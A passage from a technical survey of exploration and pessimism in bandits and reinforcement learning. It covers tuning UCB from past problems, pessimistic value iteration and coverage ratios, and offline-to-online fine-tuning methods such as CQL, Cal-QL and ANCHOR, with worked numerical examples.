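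Sharma and Suggala prove that when rewards are normally distributed with unknown variance, no method can find the best b from the problem at hand. For every method of choosing b, there is a problem on which the method's regret stays above that of the best b by some constant factor, however long the run.

Known results for normal rewards suggest why. Suppose an inferior arm's mean is one standard deviation of the noise below the best arm's. A learner that knows the noise level has to play this arm about 2 log T times, while one that doesn't know it needs about 2.9 log T plays, or 44 percent more, because the arm might be a good one with noisier rewards that have been low so far by chance.

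Past problems can supply the missing knowledge if they come from the same distribution as the new one. The method replays UCB on each past problem with different values of b and picks the value with the lowest average regret. There are infinitely many values to try, but for a fixed set of rewards, regret can change only when a change in b alters which arm UCB plays in some round. Regret is therefore constant between a finite number of breakpoints. Sharma and Suggala's algorithm finds these breakpoints, so it has to check only one value in each interval.

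Getting within ε of the best average regret per round requires on the order of (log Q + log(1/δ))/ε² past problems, where Q is the expected number of intervals. For rewards of 0 or 1, log Q is at most about log(2T). With T = 2,000 and ε = δ = 0.05, this comes to about 4,500 problems, ignoring constants. Even a company with many launches is unlikely to have that many.

Learning b can help even when past problems don't show which arm is good. In an example by Sharma and Suggala, two arms have different means, and the better arm changes at random from one problem to the next. Past averages are useless as a starting point, but by symmetry the same b is best whichever arm is better.

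They tested the method on choosing a learning rate, which controls how fast a neural network adjusts during training. The arms were 11 learning rates, and the reward was the network's accuracy at classifying images. UCB tuned on 200 past problems had much lower regret over a million rounds than two methods that chose among ten values of b while running. But the past problems were very close to the new ones. They differed only in the share of wrong labels and the depth of the network, which gives 20 combinations per dataset, so nearly every new problem was of a type in the training set. Each training run also lasted only 20 rounds, far fewer than the theory requires for a million-round test.

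The same approach should work for OTO's α. With fixed rewards and a fixed history, OTO's choice in each round changes at one value of α, so regret is again constant between breakpoints. Sharma and Suggala leave algorithms unlike UCB to future work, but *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2025) has since extended their technique to a different family of algorithms, designed for arms whose rewards improve as the learner plays them.

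The data requirement is harder to meet, because to replay an algorithm with a different setting, the company has to know what rewards the unchosen arms would have given. Sharma and Suggala assume either that someone played every arm T times in each past problem, or that someone ran the algorithm afresh for each interval of b. Ordinary logs contain much less. A company that always kept its established video has no record of how its other videos would have performed, so it can't judge from its logs whether a larger α would have done better.

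## Pessimism and optimism when actions have later consequences

The bandit model assumes that showing a visitor one video doesn't affect what the company can do next, but many decisions have later consequences. The first page a visitor opens determines which videos the company can show afterwards, and a patient's first drug can rule out later treatments.

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. In each step, the learner observes the current situation, called the state, and chooses an action. It then receives a reward between 0 and 1 and moves to a new state. The probabilities of moving to each state, called transition probabilities, depend only on the current state and action. After H steps the episode ends and a new one begins. A policy specifies an action for every state and step, and its value at a state is the average total reward it earns from there to the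 end of the episode. In this report the horizon is still T, which now counts episodes, although researchers often use the term for H. A bandit is the special case with one state and one step.

### How an error spreads

If the rewards and transition probabilities are known, a planner can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. In that step, an action is worth its expected reward, and a state is worth as much as its best action. One step earlier, an action is worth its expected reward plus the expected value of the next state. With only a log, the planner has to use the observed average rewards and transition frequencies instead.

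Suppose the video company first shows each new visitor a banner for either sport or music. The visitor then opens one of two pages, and the company shows one of that page's two videos. Only the video earns a reward, which is again the share watched. The log covers 1,125 visitors:

| State | Action | Records | Observed result | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home page | Sport banner | 900 | 80% open sport, 20% music | 0.050 |
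| Home page | Music banner | 225 | 20% open sport, 80% music | 0.100 |
| Sport page | Video 1 | 729 | average 0.60 | 0.056 |
| Sport page | Video 2 | 36 | average 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Music page | Video 3 | 351 | average 0.50 | 0.080 |
| Music page | Video 4 | 9 | average 0.80 | 0.500 |

We assume that every observed result is exactly right except that of video 4, whose true mean is 0.45. A greedy planner ignores the penalties and values the music page at 0.80 and the sport page at 0.60. It values the music banner at 0.2 · 0.60 + 0.8 · 0.80 = 0.76 and the sport banner at 0.64. So it shows the music banner, then video 4 on the music page, and actually earns 0.48 per visitor. The best policy shows the sport banner, then video 1 or video 3, and earns 0.58.

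The log has accurate data on both banners, from hundreds of visitors each, but the planner chooses the wrong one because of nine lucky records on a later page. In a longer episode, the same overestimate would raise the estimated value of every state that leads to the music page, then of the states that lead to those. The planner also takes the highest estimate at each state as it works backward, so the optimizer's curse applies again each time.

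### Pessimistic value iteration

Pessimistic value iteration makes the same backward calculation but subtracts a penalty from each estimate. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call their version PEVI, and Rashidinejad and colleagues call theirs VI-LCB. The planner estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from the log. Starting at the last step, it lowers the estimated value of each state-action pair by a penalty that is smaller when the log has more records of that pair. It gives each state the highest of its lowered estimates, then uses these values to calculate the estimates one step earlier and subtracts a penalty from those too.

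The penalties in the table are 1.5/√n for n records. By Hoeffding's inequality, a bound of this width fails at most 1.1 percent of the time. When every step has a reward, the penalty must also grow with the number of steps left, because the value can be as large as that number.

The next table shows the results of subtracting the penalty, leaving it out and adding it, with values above 1 reduced to 1.

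| | Subtracted | Left out | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport page | 0.544 (video 1) | 0.60 (video 1) | 0.75 (video 2) |
| Music page | 0.420 (video 3) | 0.80 (video 4) | 1 (video 4) |
| Sport banner | 0.470 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Music banner | 0.345 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Banner chosen | Sport | Music | Music |

Pessimism finds the best policy here. Changing the penalty's sign makes it a bonus, and the same calculation becomes an optimistic exploration rule of the kind that learners without logs use. The bonus for video 4 raises the estimated value of the music page, and therefore of the music banner, so the learner steers visitors towards the page where it has most to learn. A bonus that applied only to the immediate choice would affect visitors already on the music page but would not send anyone there. Working backwards spreads errors, but it also lets an optimistic learner plan several steps ahead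 to reach something it hasn't tried.

### What pessimism removes

Jin and colleagues split the loss of any policy that a planner derives from a log into three parts. Let the local error of an action be the amount by which its estimate exceeds its true expected reward plus the average estimated value of the next state. The loss compared with the best policy is then the sum of

- the local errors that the chosen policy meets on its way through the episode,
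- minus the local errors that the best policy would meet,
- plus, in the states the best policy would visit, the estimates of its actions minus those of the planner's actions.

The third part is never positive if the planner always picks the action with the highest estimate. In the example, the greedy planner's only local error is 0.35 for video 4. Its policy incurs this error 80 percent of the time, so the first part is 0.28. The second part is zero because the best policy never shows video 4. The third part is −0.18, so the total loss is 0.10, the difference between 0.58 and 0.48.

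Jin and colleagues call the first part spurious correlation. It is the optimizer's curse applied to whole policies. If pessimism's penalties are large enough to cover the errors, no local error is positive, so the first part can't add to the loss.

A drawback is that pessimism also underestimates the value of the best policy. Jin and colleagues prove that the loss is at most twice the total penalty that the best policy incurs on average. In the example this is 2 · (0.050 + 0.8 · 0.056 + 0.2 · 0.080), or about 0.22. The penalty of 0.50 for video 4 isn't included because the best policy doesn't show that video. If video 4 had a true mean of 0.90 instead, the best policy would show the music banner and then video 4. The bound would rise to 1.02, too large to guarantee anything, and pessimism would lose 0.26 by choosing the sport banner.

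Jin and colleagues call this remaining part intrinsic uncertainty and show that it is unavoidable in the worst case. Their proof covers problems in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. For these problems, PEVI's penalty is a multiple of the width that LinOtO uses, and PEVI matches their lower limit for all methods up to factors of d and H. Their conclusion that no other policy can do better with the same log holds only in the worst case. Their model includes bandits, and on some bandit problems greedy and UCB make better choices than LCB.

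Their assumptions about the log are unusually weak. Whoever collected it may have chosen actions in any way, including by reacting to earlier results, which many of the bandit proofs rule out. The recorded rewards and next states must still depend only on the recorded state and action. This assumption fails if, for example, the marketing department chose banners using something it knew about each visitor but didn't record.

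### How many records it takes

Researchers express such guarantees in terms of the size of the log by extending the coverage ratio C* from bandits. For each state, action and step, they divide how often the best policy uses the action in that state by how often the action appears there in the log, and C* is the largest of these ratios. In the example, C* is 1.25 if video 4 is bad. If video 4 is the best video on the music page, with a mean of 0.90, C* is 100, because the best policy would show it to 80 percent of visitors and only 0.8 percent of visitors in the log saw it.

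Long episodes can make C* very large. Suppose that only one sequence of ten actions leads to a valuable state, and the logging policy picks the right action half the time at each step. Then only one episode in 1,024 reaches that state. The logging policy differs from the best policy by only a factor of two at each step, but over ten steps these factors multiply to make C* about 1,000.

Rashidinejad and colleagues study endless episodes in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ below 1, so 1/(1 − γ) corresponds to H. Apart from constants and logarithms, VI-LCB needs SC*/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) records to come within ε of the best policy's value, where S is the number of states. Their lower limit on the number of records any method needs, for C* of 2 or more, has (1 − γ)³ in place of (1 − γ)⁵. For episodes of H steps, the two results correspond to H⁵SC*/ε² and H³SC*/ε² episodes,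 which differ by a factor of 100 when H is 10.

*Policy Finetuning* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) closed this gap for small ε. Using Bernstein's inequality in place of Hoeffding's removes one factor of H. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible noise at every step, but the steps can't all be that noisy, because the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and H and so has variance at most H²/4.

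The other factor comes from how the proof uses the log. Hoeffding's inequality requires the values of the next states to be fixed before the planner uses the transitions, but the planner estimates both from the same log. Rashidinejad and colleagues avoid this by using fresh records in each round of the calculation, which leaves only a fraction of the log for each round. Xie and colleagues first compute rough values with VI-LCB. They can then use a large share of the log for all steps at once, and need separate records only to estimate small corrections.

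This bound has a second term, H^5.5 SC*/ε, which is negligible only when ε is below about H^(−2.5). For ten steps, this means coming within 0.003 of the best total, on a scale from 0 to 10, which takes on the order of 100 million times SC* episodes. For a more realistic ε of 1, the second term is about 316,000 times SC*, more than the 100,000 times SC* in the bound for plain VI-LCB.

A later result by Chen and colleagues, published in 2024, achieves the rate H³SC*/ε² at every accuracy. This settles the minimax rate for small finite problems, up to logarithms. For discounted problems, the algorithm is VI-LCB with a Bernstein penalty, and it reuses the whole log in every round. The proof handles the dependence this creates by comparing the estimated values with values that hardly depend on the records involved. For episodes of H steps, a variant splits the log in two.

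In this result, the required number of records grows in proportion to the number of states. The number of transition probabilities grows with the square of the number of states, so a problem with 100,000 states and ten actions has 100 billion. Chen and colleagues note that the planner can find a nearly optimal policy from far fewer records than it would need to estimate all these probabilities accurately. LCB-Q is a method that saves memory by storing no transition estimates and reading the log only once, but with a Hoeffding penalty, the number of records its guarantee requires again scales with H⁵.

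C* can also make an evenly spread log look worse than it is. If the records cover 100 states and ten actions evenly, and the best policy stays in one state, C* is 1,000. Chen and colleagues describe a refined ratio that caps the best policy's use of any action in a state at 1/S, where S is the number of states. This ratio is 10 in the example, and many of their bounds still hold when it replaces C*.

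### Fine-tuning with new episodes

A learner that can collect new episodes may aim for a good final policy or for low regret while learning. An engineer testing a robot in a laboratory doesn't mind bad episodes if the final policy is good, but the video company loses money on every bad episode, so it wants low regret. Most of the theory on combining logs with new data, often called hybrid reinforcement learning, is about finding a good final policy.

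Xie and colleagues study a learner that can run a reference policy as often as it likes, instead of learning from a fixed log. They assume that this policy covers the best one with a finite C*. The learner can apply pessimism to data from the reference policy, which takes about H³SC*/ε² episodes, or ignore that policy and explore optimistically from scratch, which takes about H³SA/ε², where A is the number of actions. They prove that in the worst case no algorithm can use fewer episodes than the smaller of these numbers, apart from constants and logarithms, even if it mixes the two approaches.

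The proof uses problems made up of many separate bandits with A arms each. The best arm is always among the first C* arms, and the reference policy picks each of those with equal probability. With 20 arms and a C* of 5, the reference policy narrows the search to five arms, but the learner still has to try all five.

When it is unclear whether C* is smaller than A, a learner can run both approaches side by side, then test the two final policies and keep the better one. This roughly doubles the number of episodes, and it works because only the final policy matters. If regret counted, the company would also have to count the reward lost in the episodes run with the less successful approach.

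Mixing the approaches can help when coverage is incomplete. Xie and colleagues consider a reference policy that covers the best policy only up to step h, with a ratio of C until then. Their algorithm, HOOVI, follows the reference policy for h steps and explores the rest of the episode optimistically. It then learns the first h steps by pessimism, using lower bounds on the values of the later ones. Leaving out logarithms, it needs

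( H²hSC + (H − h)³SAC² ) / ε²

episodes. Take ten steps and 20 actions, where exploring from scratch needs 20,000S/ε² episodes. With C = 2, HOOVI needs 1,880S/ε² if coverage lasts for nine steps and 11,000S/ε² if it lasts for five. With C = 5 and five covered steps it needs 65,000S/ε², so the learner would do better to ignore the reference policy.

In *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2023) allow the gaps to be anywhere in the episode. They define C*(σ) as the smallest coverage ratio that remains after leaving out a share σ of the best policy's visits, where σ is averaged over the steps. Suppose again that video 4 is the best choice on the music page. With nothing left out, the ratio is 100. Leaving out video 4 removes 80 percent of the visits in the second of two steps, so σ is 0.4, and C*(0.4) is 5, the ratio for the music banner.

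The algorithm spends a third of its new episodes estimating how often different policies visit each state. It spends another third imitating the log, which is useful if the log came from experts, and the last third exploring what the log may have missed. It then applies pessimistic value iteration to the new episodes from the last two thirds and to half of the log. It uses the other half only to plan the data collection, which keeps the two stages statistically independent. The learner doesn't look at rewards until it has collected all the data, so it can't avoid bad episodes.

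For any σ, about H³SC*(σ)/ε² episodes in total are enough if H³SA·min(Hσ, 1)/ε² of them are new. The learner doesn't need σ as an input. With ten steps, 20 actions, σ = 0.01 and C*(σ) = 2, a learner that combines a log with an equal number of new episodes needs about a fifth as many episodes in total as one that explores from scratch. But once σ reaches 1/H, here 0.1, the bound on new episodes is no better than the bound for a learner without a log.

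These rates apply only when both the log and the new data are very large. When the algorithm plans how to imitate the log, it ignores any action whose frequency is below a threshold that includes the term H⁴S⁴A⁴ divided by the number of preparatory episodes per step. For ten steps, ten states and two actions, the numerator is 1.6 billion. Li and colleagues therefore show that partial coverage can reduce the new data needed, but they don't provide a practical method for problems of ordinary size.

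### Adding the log to an optimistic learner

A simpler approach is to warm-start UCB, as in bandits. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) do this in *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need*. Their algorithm pools the log with all new episodes and is optimistic while it can still learn, always running the policy with the highest upper bound. If the user wants a final policy, the algorithm is pessimistic and picks the one with the highest lower bound, because it can no longer learn from new episodes.

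The analysis covers any method of estimating values whose squared uncertainties, summed over all the policies it runs, stay within a limit. Write N for the number of logged episodes. Leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the problem, the final policy's loss is at most

1/√(N/C_best + T),

and the regret against the best policy over T episodes is at most

T/√(N/C_bad + T).

C_best measures how much harder it is to evaluate the best policy from the log than to evaluate the logging policy. C_bad is the largest value of the same measure among policies that are clearly worse than the best. The log should therefore cover the best policy if the goal is a good final policy, and the clearly worse policies if the goal is low regret, as in the bandit case.

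Suppose the log has 10,000 episodes from the best policy and the learner runs 1,000 more. The bound on the final policy's loss is the same as after 11,000 new episodes. But if the log has no data on the alternatives, C_bad is infinite and the regret bound is √T, or about 32, as it would be without a log. A more varied log with a C_bad of 4 lowers the regret bound to about 17.

Huang and colleagues tested this on a small Markov decision process with three steps, five states and ten actions, and on a contextual bandit with linear rewards, running 100 trials on each. Logs from the optimal policy led to the best final policies, but regret was lower with logs from worse policies. In the Markov decision process, a learner with a log from the optimal policy had slightly higher regret than one with no log. The log had lowered the upper confidence bounds of the good actions, so the learner tried the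 others more often.

The claim in the title is too strong for the first aim. In small finite problems, Huang and colleagues' bound on the final policy's loss contains a factor of √(H⁴SA), while the bound for pessimism on a log from the best policy contains only √(H³S). With ten steps and 20 actions, their bound doesn't become the smaller one until there are 199 times as many new episodes as logged ones. The algorithm may well do better than its bound, since it also ends with a pessimistic choice. The paper also describes C_best as smaller than the usual coverage ratio, C*, but its inequality shows only that C_best is at most the square of C*, and in some problems C_best is close to that square. Their lower bound for all algorithms uses a bandit with two arms, so it confirms how the loss depends on the amount of data but not how it depends on the number of steps, states or actions.

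### The missing counterpart to OTO

None of these results guarantees performance close to the better of LCB and UCB at every horizon, which is the goal of OTO in bandits. Xie and colleagues and Li and colleagues evaluate only the final policy, so their guarantees don't limit the reward lost before that. Huang and colleagues bound regret, but only against the best policy. Their learner follows UCB from the first episode, so with the log in the example it would start with the music banner and video 4 even if only one visitor were left.

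Existing methods provide some of what an exploration budget needs. Pessimistic value iteration gives a safe policy and a lower bound on its value. The exploration method inside HOOVI keeps lower bounds on the values of the policies it runs and upper bounds on the best achievable value. A learner could add up these lower bounds over the episodes and explore only while the total stayed above a safe level.

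The difficult part is bounding the regret against the best policy, because the regret that OTO's budget adds grows with the number of arms. If every policy counted as an arm, a problem with 100 states, ten steps and two actions would have 2^1000 arms. A useful bound would have to account for policies sharing states and actions, so that one episode provides information about many policies.

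## Conservative values in deep reinforcement learning

Pessimistic value iteration counts how often the log contains each pair of state and action. A robot arm has infinitely many positions and can move each joint by any amount, so its log almost never contains the same pair twice. Deep reinforcement learning handles such problems with neural networks. One network, the critic, takes a state s and an action a and outputs an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward. Another, the actor, chooses the actions, and training moves it towards actions for which the critic's estimate is high.

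The critic outputs a value for any action, including actions missing from the logged data. Its values for these missing actions are extrapolations, and no bound like Hoeffding's inequality limits their error, because that inequality needs several independent rewards from the same arm. The width in LinOtO needs fixed features, whereas a network learns its features during training. Researchers therefore use rougher substitutes for the confidence radius.

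### A penalty on unrecorded actions

The usual loss for training a critic is the squared difference between Q(s, a) and a target, which is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced, adds a penalty to this loss:

λ · [ average Q(s, a) over logged states, with a chosen by the actor

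− average Q(s, a) over logged pairs ]

+ ½ · average of ( Q(s, a) − r − γQ̄(s′, a′) )².

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ the next state, a′ the action the actor chooses in s′, γ the discount factor and Q̄ a delayed copy of the critic. The penalty, weighted by λ, lowers the critic's values for the actor's choices and raises them for logged actions. If the actor behaves exactly like the logging policy, the two effects cancel.

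In a bandit with a separate value for each arm, setting the derivative of this loss to zero gives

Q_i = a_i − λ(π_i/q_i − 1),

where a_i is the arm's observed average, π_i the probability that the actor chooses it and q_i its share of the log. The table applies this to the video company's log, with λ = 0.05 and an actor that chooses the three videos equally often. It also shows what happens if the log has ten times as many records with the same averages and proportions.

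| Arm | LCB, 429 records | LCB, 4,290 records | CQL, either log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.528 | 0.577 | 0.632 |
| 2 | 0.414 | 0.610 | 0.464 |
| 3 | −0.215 | 0.274 | −1.238 |

With the longer log, LCB switches to the second video, which has the highest average. CQL still ranks the first video highest, because its penalty depends on each video's share of the log and not on the number of records. Someone therefore has to reduce λ by hand as the log grows.

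CQL's values are also not always lower bounds for individual arms, since the first video's value of 0.632 is above its average of 0.60. The penalty lowers the average value of the actor's choices, here from 0.60 to −0.05. For an arm with no records, the loss has no minimum, so the value can keep falling. A network's shared weights limit this, but in a sequential problem the low values also enter the targets for earlier steps.

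*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) reduces this excess pessimism with targets that use several consecutive recorded rewards. These targets bring the learned values closer to those of the logging policy. The method did better than existing one-step methods on D4RL, a widely used collection of logs for simulated tasks.

### Disagreement and imitation

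An ensemble is a group of critics that start from different random weights. Their estimates tend to be similar for actions like those in the log and to differ for others, so using the lowest estimate penalizes unfamiliar actions most. If two critics have independent, normally distributed errors, the lower estimate is on average 0.56 standard deviations too low. Unlike a confidence bound, the lowest estimate has no known failure probability, because critics trained on the same log can have the same errors.

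Other methods keep the actor close to the logged actions, which makes them conservative without having to measure uncertainty. TD3+BC adds a term to the actor's training objective that favors imitating those actions. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains its critic only on actions in the log, so it never uses value estimates for unrecorded ones. Its actor then imitates the logged actions, giving more weight to those with high estimated values.

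### The early drop and Cal-QL

After learning from the log, an agent can continue to train on data it collects itself, which researchers call online fine-tuning. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a simulated robot that had to pick up an object and put it in the right place. CQL, IQL, TD3+BC and AWAC (another method that keeps the actor near the log) all started with a score of about 0.5 out of 1. IQL, TD3+BC and AWAC then improved slowly. CQL's score fell as soon as fine-tuning began and took a lot of new data to recover.

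Values that are far too low can cause such a drop. Suppose a logged action is worth 0.6, but the critic values it at −0.5. An unrecorded action is worth 0.3, and the critic values it at −0.8. If the robot tries the unrecorded action, training raises the critic's estimate towards 0.3. Once the estimate passes −0.5, the actor switches to that action, even though it is worse. When the critic undervalues every action this severely, whatever the robot has just tried looks good by comparison. LCB doesn't have this problem in a bandit if the good arm appears many times in the log, because the arm's lower bound is then close to its true mean.

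Nakamoto and colleagues found that CQL's values were indeed far below the true returns before fine-tuning and jumped when it began. Performance recovered in the same period as the values reached the right range. Their correction, Cal-QL, changes one term of the loss. In the average over the actor's choices, it replaces Q(s, a) with

max( Q(s, a), V(s) ),

where V(s) is the value of a reference policy, usually the logging policy. The returns that followed each state in the log provide an estimate of V(s). Once an action's value is below V(s), the penalty stops lowering it.

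They call a critic calibrated if the average value it assigns to the actor's choices is at least V(s) in every logged state. Suppose V(s) is 0.5 in the example and the actor always chooses the logged action. A calibrated critic assigns that action a value of at least 0.5, so the new action, worth 0.3, can't overtake it. A new action worth 0.55 still might, although the logged one is better. Calibration works because a log usually shows how much reward the logging policy earned, even if it has little data on the alternatives. LCB's guarantee against the logging policy relies on the same fact.

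Cal-QL outperformed the leading earlier methods on 9 of 11 tasks. Unlike much of the later experimental work, the paper defines its goal as low cumulative regret during fine-tuning and proves a regret bound for an idealized version of the algorithm.

### Sampling from beliefs

In *Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue that worst-case analysis can't settle the choice between pessimism and optimism, because either can perform badly when an arm has few records. They instead measure average regret under the learner's beliefs and use Thompson sampling, which acts on a random draw from those beliefs.

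For problems with linear rewards and transitions, they bound the regret over T steps by a constant times

√(N/C + T) − √(N/C),

leaving out logarithms. N is the size of the log, and C is a coverage ratio averaged over the posterior. If N/C is 10,000, the expression is 0.005 for a single step and 41 for 10,000 steps. Without a log, it would be 1 and 100. UCB has no comparable limit on its loss in the first step, and LCB's regret can grow in proportion to T. If the log is unlikely to cover the best policy, however, C is very large and the log barely improves the bound.

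Thompson sampling avoids both failures, but it isn't the best rule at every horizon. In the earlier example, one arm has a known mean of 0.6 and the other has a uniform prior on its mean. Thompson sampling tries the unknown arm first with probability 0.4, the chance that it is the better arm, however many rounds remain. With one round left, its expected reward is 0.04 lower than that of the greedy rule, which is optimal in that case. With four rounds left, trying the unknown arm first is better, but Thompson sampling does so only 40 percent of the time.

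For neural networks, Hu and colleagues approximate the posterior by training on random resamples of the logged data. They report better results than existing methods on various benchmarks, and Thompson sampling also did better in their experiments on small bandits.

### Separating old data from the penalty

Many fine-tuning methods keep the conservative penalty and mix logged data into each batch of new data. In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) changed these one at a time, using CQL on four simulated robot tasks with five runs per setting. When no logged data were used, removing the penalty left the final success rate as good or better on all four tasks. Removing the logged data while keeping the penalty often made the success rate drop sharply early on. The main exception was a door-opening task, where the pretrained policy rarely succeeded anyway.

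So the penalty mainly limited the final result, while the old data prevented the early collapse. Values that are too low may still contribute to that collapse, but there is fairly strong evidence that they don't fully explain it. When Cho and colleagues added a term that kept the critic close to its pretrained version, the critic's values changed more slowly, but performance still collapsed. Neither sudden changes in the values nor a mistaken preference for new actions reliably predicted when performance would collapse.

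Their method, ANCHOR, therefore restrains the actor by penalizing departures from the pretrained policy, then reduces this penalty to zero over the first 40,000 to 160,000 steps. It also drops the conservative penalty in four of six tasks and cuts its weight from 5 to 1 in the other two. The tasks involve a four-legged robot in a maze, a robot arm in a kitchen, and a robotic hand that opens a door or turns a pen. Each method had 400,000 online steps and no access to old data.

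The table gives averages over the six tasks. WSRL collects some data with the pretrained policy before it resumes training, PORL discards the pretrained critic, and SAC is a standard online algorithm that starts from scratch.

| Method | Success before fine-tuning | Largest drop in first 100,000 steps | Success at 400,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| WSRL | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
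| PORL | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Cal-QL | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| CQL | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| IQL | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| SAC | – | – | 0.30 |

IQL's drop is small partly because its success rate was already low. CQL and Cal-QL fell to zero on both kitchen tasks. This is a hard test for Cal-QL, which its designers fine-tuned on a mixture of old and new data. Cho and colleagues chose ANCHOR's settings for each task from 18 combinations, but mostly used the published settings for the other methods. This tuning may explain some of ANCHOR's lead, although ANCHOR still reduced the early drop when the actor penalty was changed moderately.

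Keeping the actor penalty at full strength limited later improvement, and leaving it out brought the collapse back. ANCHOR thus starts cautiously and explores later, like Conservative UCB, whereas OTO with a known horizon does the opposite. ANCHOR's schedule doesn't depend on how much reward exploration has lost so far. On a larger maze, ANCHOR finished below its starting level, and only Cal-QL improved meaningfully.

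### Protecting the policy or reusing the log

In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) compare the pretrained policy's average return with the average return in the log to predict when old data will help. Fine-tuning should protect the policy if the policy's return is higher, and keep using the log if the log's is higher.

The study combined 21 logs with three pretraining methods (Cal-QL, plain imitation, and ReBRAC, which keeps the actor near the log), giving 63 settings with ten runs each. It tested two ways of protecting the policy: collecting 5,000 steps of new data before training, or keeping the conservative method from pretraining. It also tested two ways of reusing the log. Both filled half of each batch with old data, but the networks kept their weights in one and restarted from random weights in the other. The table compares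 the better method of each kind.

| Result of fine-tuning | Policy better than log | About equal | Log better than policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the policy did better | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| No clear difference | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Reusing the log did better | 2 | 4 | 19 |

The prediction was right in 45 settings and the opposite of what happened in 3. Always predicting that protecting the policy would do better would have been right in 27. Knowing the two averages before fine-tuning is therefore useful, although the rule did poorly when they were close.

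When the pretrained policy was better than the log, starting by collecting new data worked better than keeping the conservative method in 27 of 32 settings. The conservative method had a smaller early drop but improved less, and it did better overall only when the policy was already close to optimal. This agrees with the effect of the penalty in the tests by Cho and colleagues.

In 23 settings, the pretrained policy was clearly worse than the log's average. LCB can fall only a limited distance below the logging policy, but these networks had no such protection in practice. Li and colleagues also found signs of numerical failure. In a typical setting where the log was better, fine-tuning without the log raised the critic's squared error on old data above 1,000, and the critic's values diverged. Bandit theory has no equivalent of this failure, because an average over past rewards doesn't change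 when the learner plays a different arm.

### Ignoring changes that the critics dispute

*OGPO* (Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble differently from LCB. It trains robot policies that turn random noise into an action over several steps. In each state, the method samples a group of actions and uses each critic to calculate every action's advantage, meaning its value minus the group's average. If an action's advantages all have the same sign, the method uses the one closest to zero. If the signs differ, it uses zero.

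For example, advantage estimates of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.04 for one action become 0.04, while estimates of 0.10, 0.02 and −0.05 for another become 0. An LCB rule would penalize the second action because its estimates disagree. Here, the disagreement makes the action neither more nor less likely, so the policy keeps its current behavior. Using advantages also removes the error that caused CQL's early drop in the earlier example, at least if the error is uniform, because a critic whose values are all too low by 1 gives the same advantages as a correct one.

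Patil and colleagues pretrained policies by imitation to a success rate of at most 50 percent, then fine-tuned them without old data. On simulated tasks such as inserting a part or hanging up a tool, these conservative advantages greatly reduced the early drop in performance. They also stabilized learning from camera images, where imitating the robot's own successful attempts was not enough. Anecdotally, pessimistic critic updates alone did not prevent the drop, possibly because the critics overestimated some values and underestimated others.

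### When fine-tuning makes a policy worse

Fine-tuning that succeeds with standard logs doesn't always succeed with other data. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (Su, Luo and Zhang, 2025), agents gathered their own logs by learning from scratch in 12 simulated environments. After about a million steps, an offline method trained on these logs, and the agent then had 400,000 to 450,000 steps for fine-tuning. Scores are scaled so that random behavior gets 0 and ordinary online learning for the full 1.5 million steps gets 100.

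When the log was the agent's whole history, fine-tuning with IQL made the policy worse in at least ten environments. The policy's score on a hammering task fell from 180 to 99. PEX, which freezes the old policy and trains a new one beside it, lowered the score in all nine environments outside the kitchen. With two kinds of log per environment, Cal-QL improved the policy in 12 of 24 cases, but its score on one kitchen task fell from 589 to 56.

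Whether fine-tuning appeared to help or harm depended on the number of steps. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot learns to move forward, the score first dropped sharply under IQL. It was still below its starting level at 400,000 steps, but ended above it when Su and colleagues extended fine-tuning beyond the original limit to a million steps.

Coverage may also explain why Cal-QL reached 54 from an agent's own Hopper log but 103 from a D4RL log with nearly the same average return. The agent's log had a few very good episodes among many poor ones, while returns in the D4RL log were closer together. Su and colleagues suggest, without testing it separately, that pessimistic methods fail to use rare good episodes. This is plausible, since LCB's guarantee is also weak when the best arm has a small share of the log.

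### How far the experiments test the bandit theory

Unlike LCB and UCB, the methods in these experiments differ in several ways at once. In *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Lee and Park (2026) tested one of these differences by keeping the algorithm fixed and changing only how often it trained on each record. Cal-QL's average score on maze tasks ranged from 56.5 to 85.2. With uniform sampling from all records, the three algorithms they tested differed by less than 8 points. If a pessimistic method uses old data and a less pessimistic one doesn't, comparing them therefore can't show which difference mattered.

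The test in which Cho and colleagues removed only the conservative penalty is much closer to the theory. It supports the prediction that pessimism becomes a handicap when there is time to learn. But without the penalty, the algorithm explores as SAC does, by adding randomness to its actions, and unlike UCB it gives no bonus to the actions whose values are most uncertain. The experiment therefore compares pessimism with something nearer to the greedy rule.

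*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) uses optimism in the bandit sense, with whole pretrained policies as the arms. After each episode, its method predicts how much further fine-tuning could improve each policy and continues with the one with the highest upper confidence bound. The method consistently beat standard approaches in the paper's experiments.

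Their small worked example also shows that the best choice depends on the horizon. A reliable option produces a policy worth 1 with probability 0.9, and otherwise 0. A risky option produces a policy worth 3 or 2, with probability 0.1 each, and otherwise 0. If the user keeps the best policy found, the reliable option is the better first choice with two attempts left, but the risky one is very slightly better with three, with an expected final value of 1.527 compared with 1.521. A failed attempt here only uses up a chance to try something else, so this problem differs from earning as much as possible along the way.

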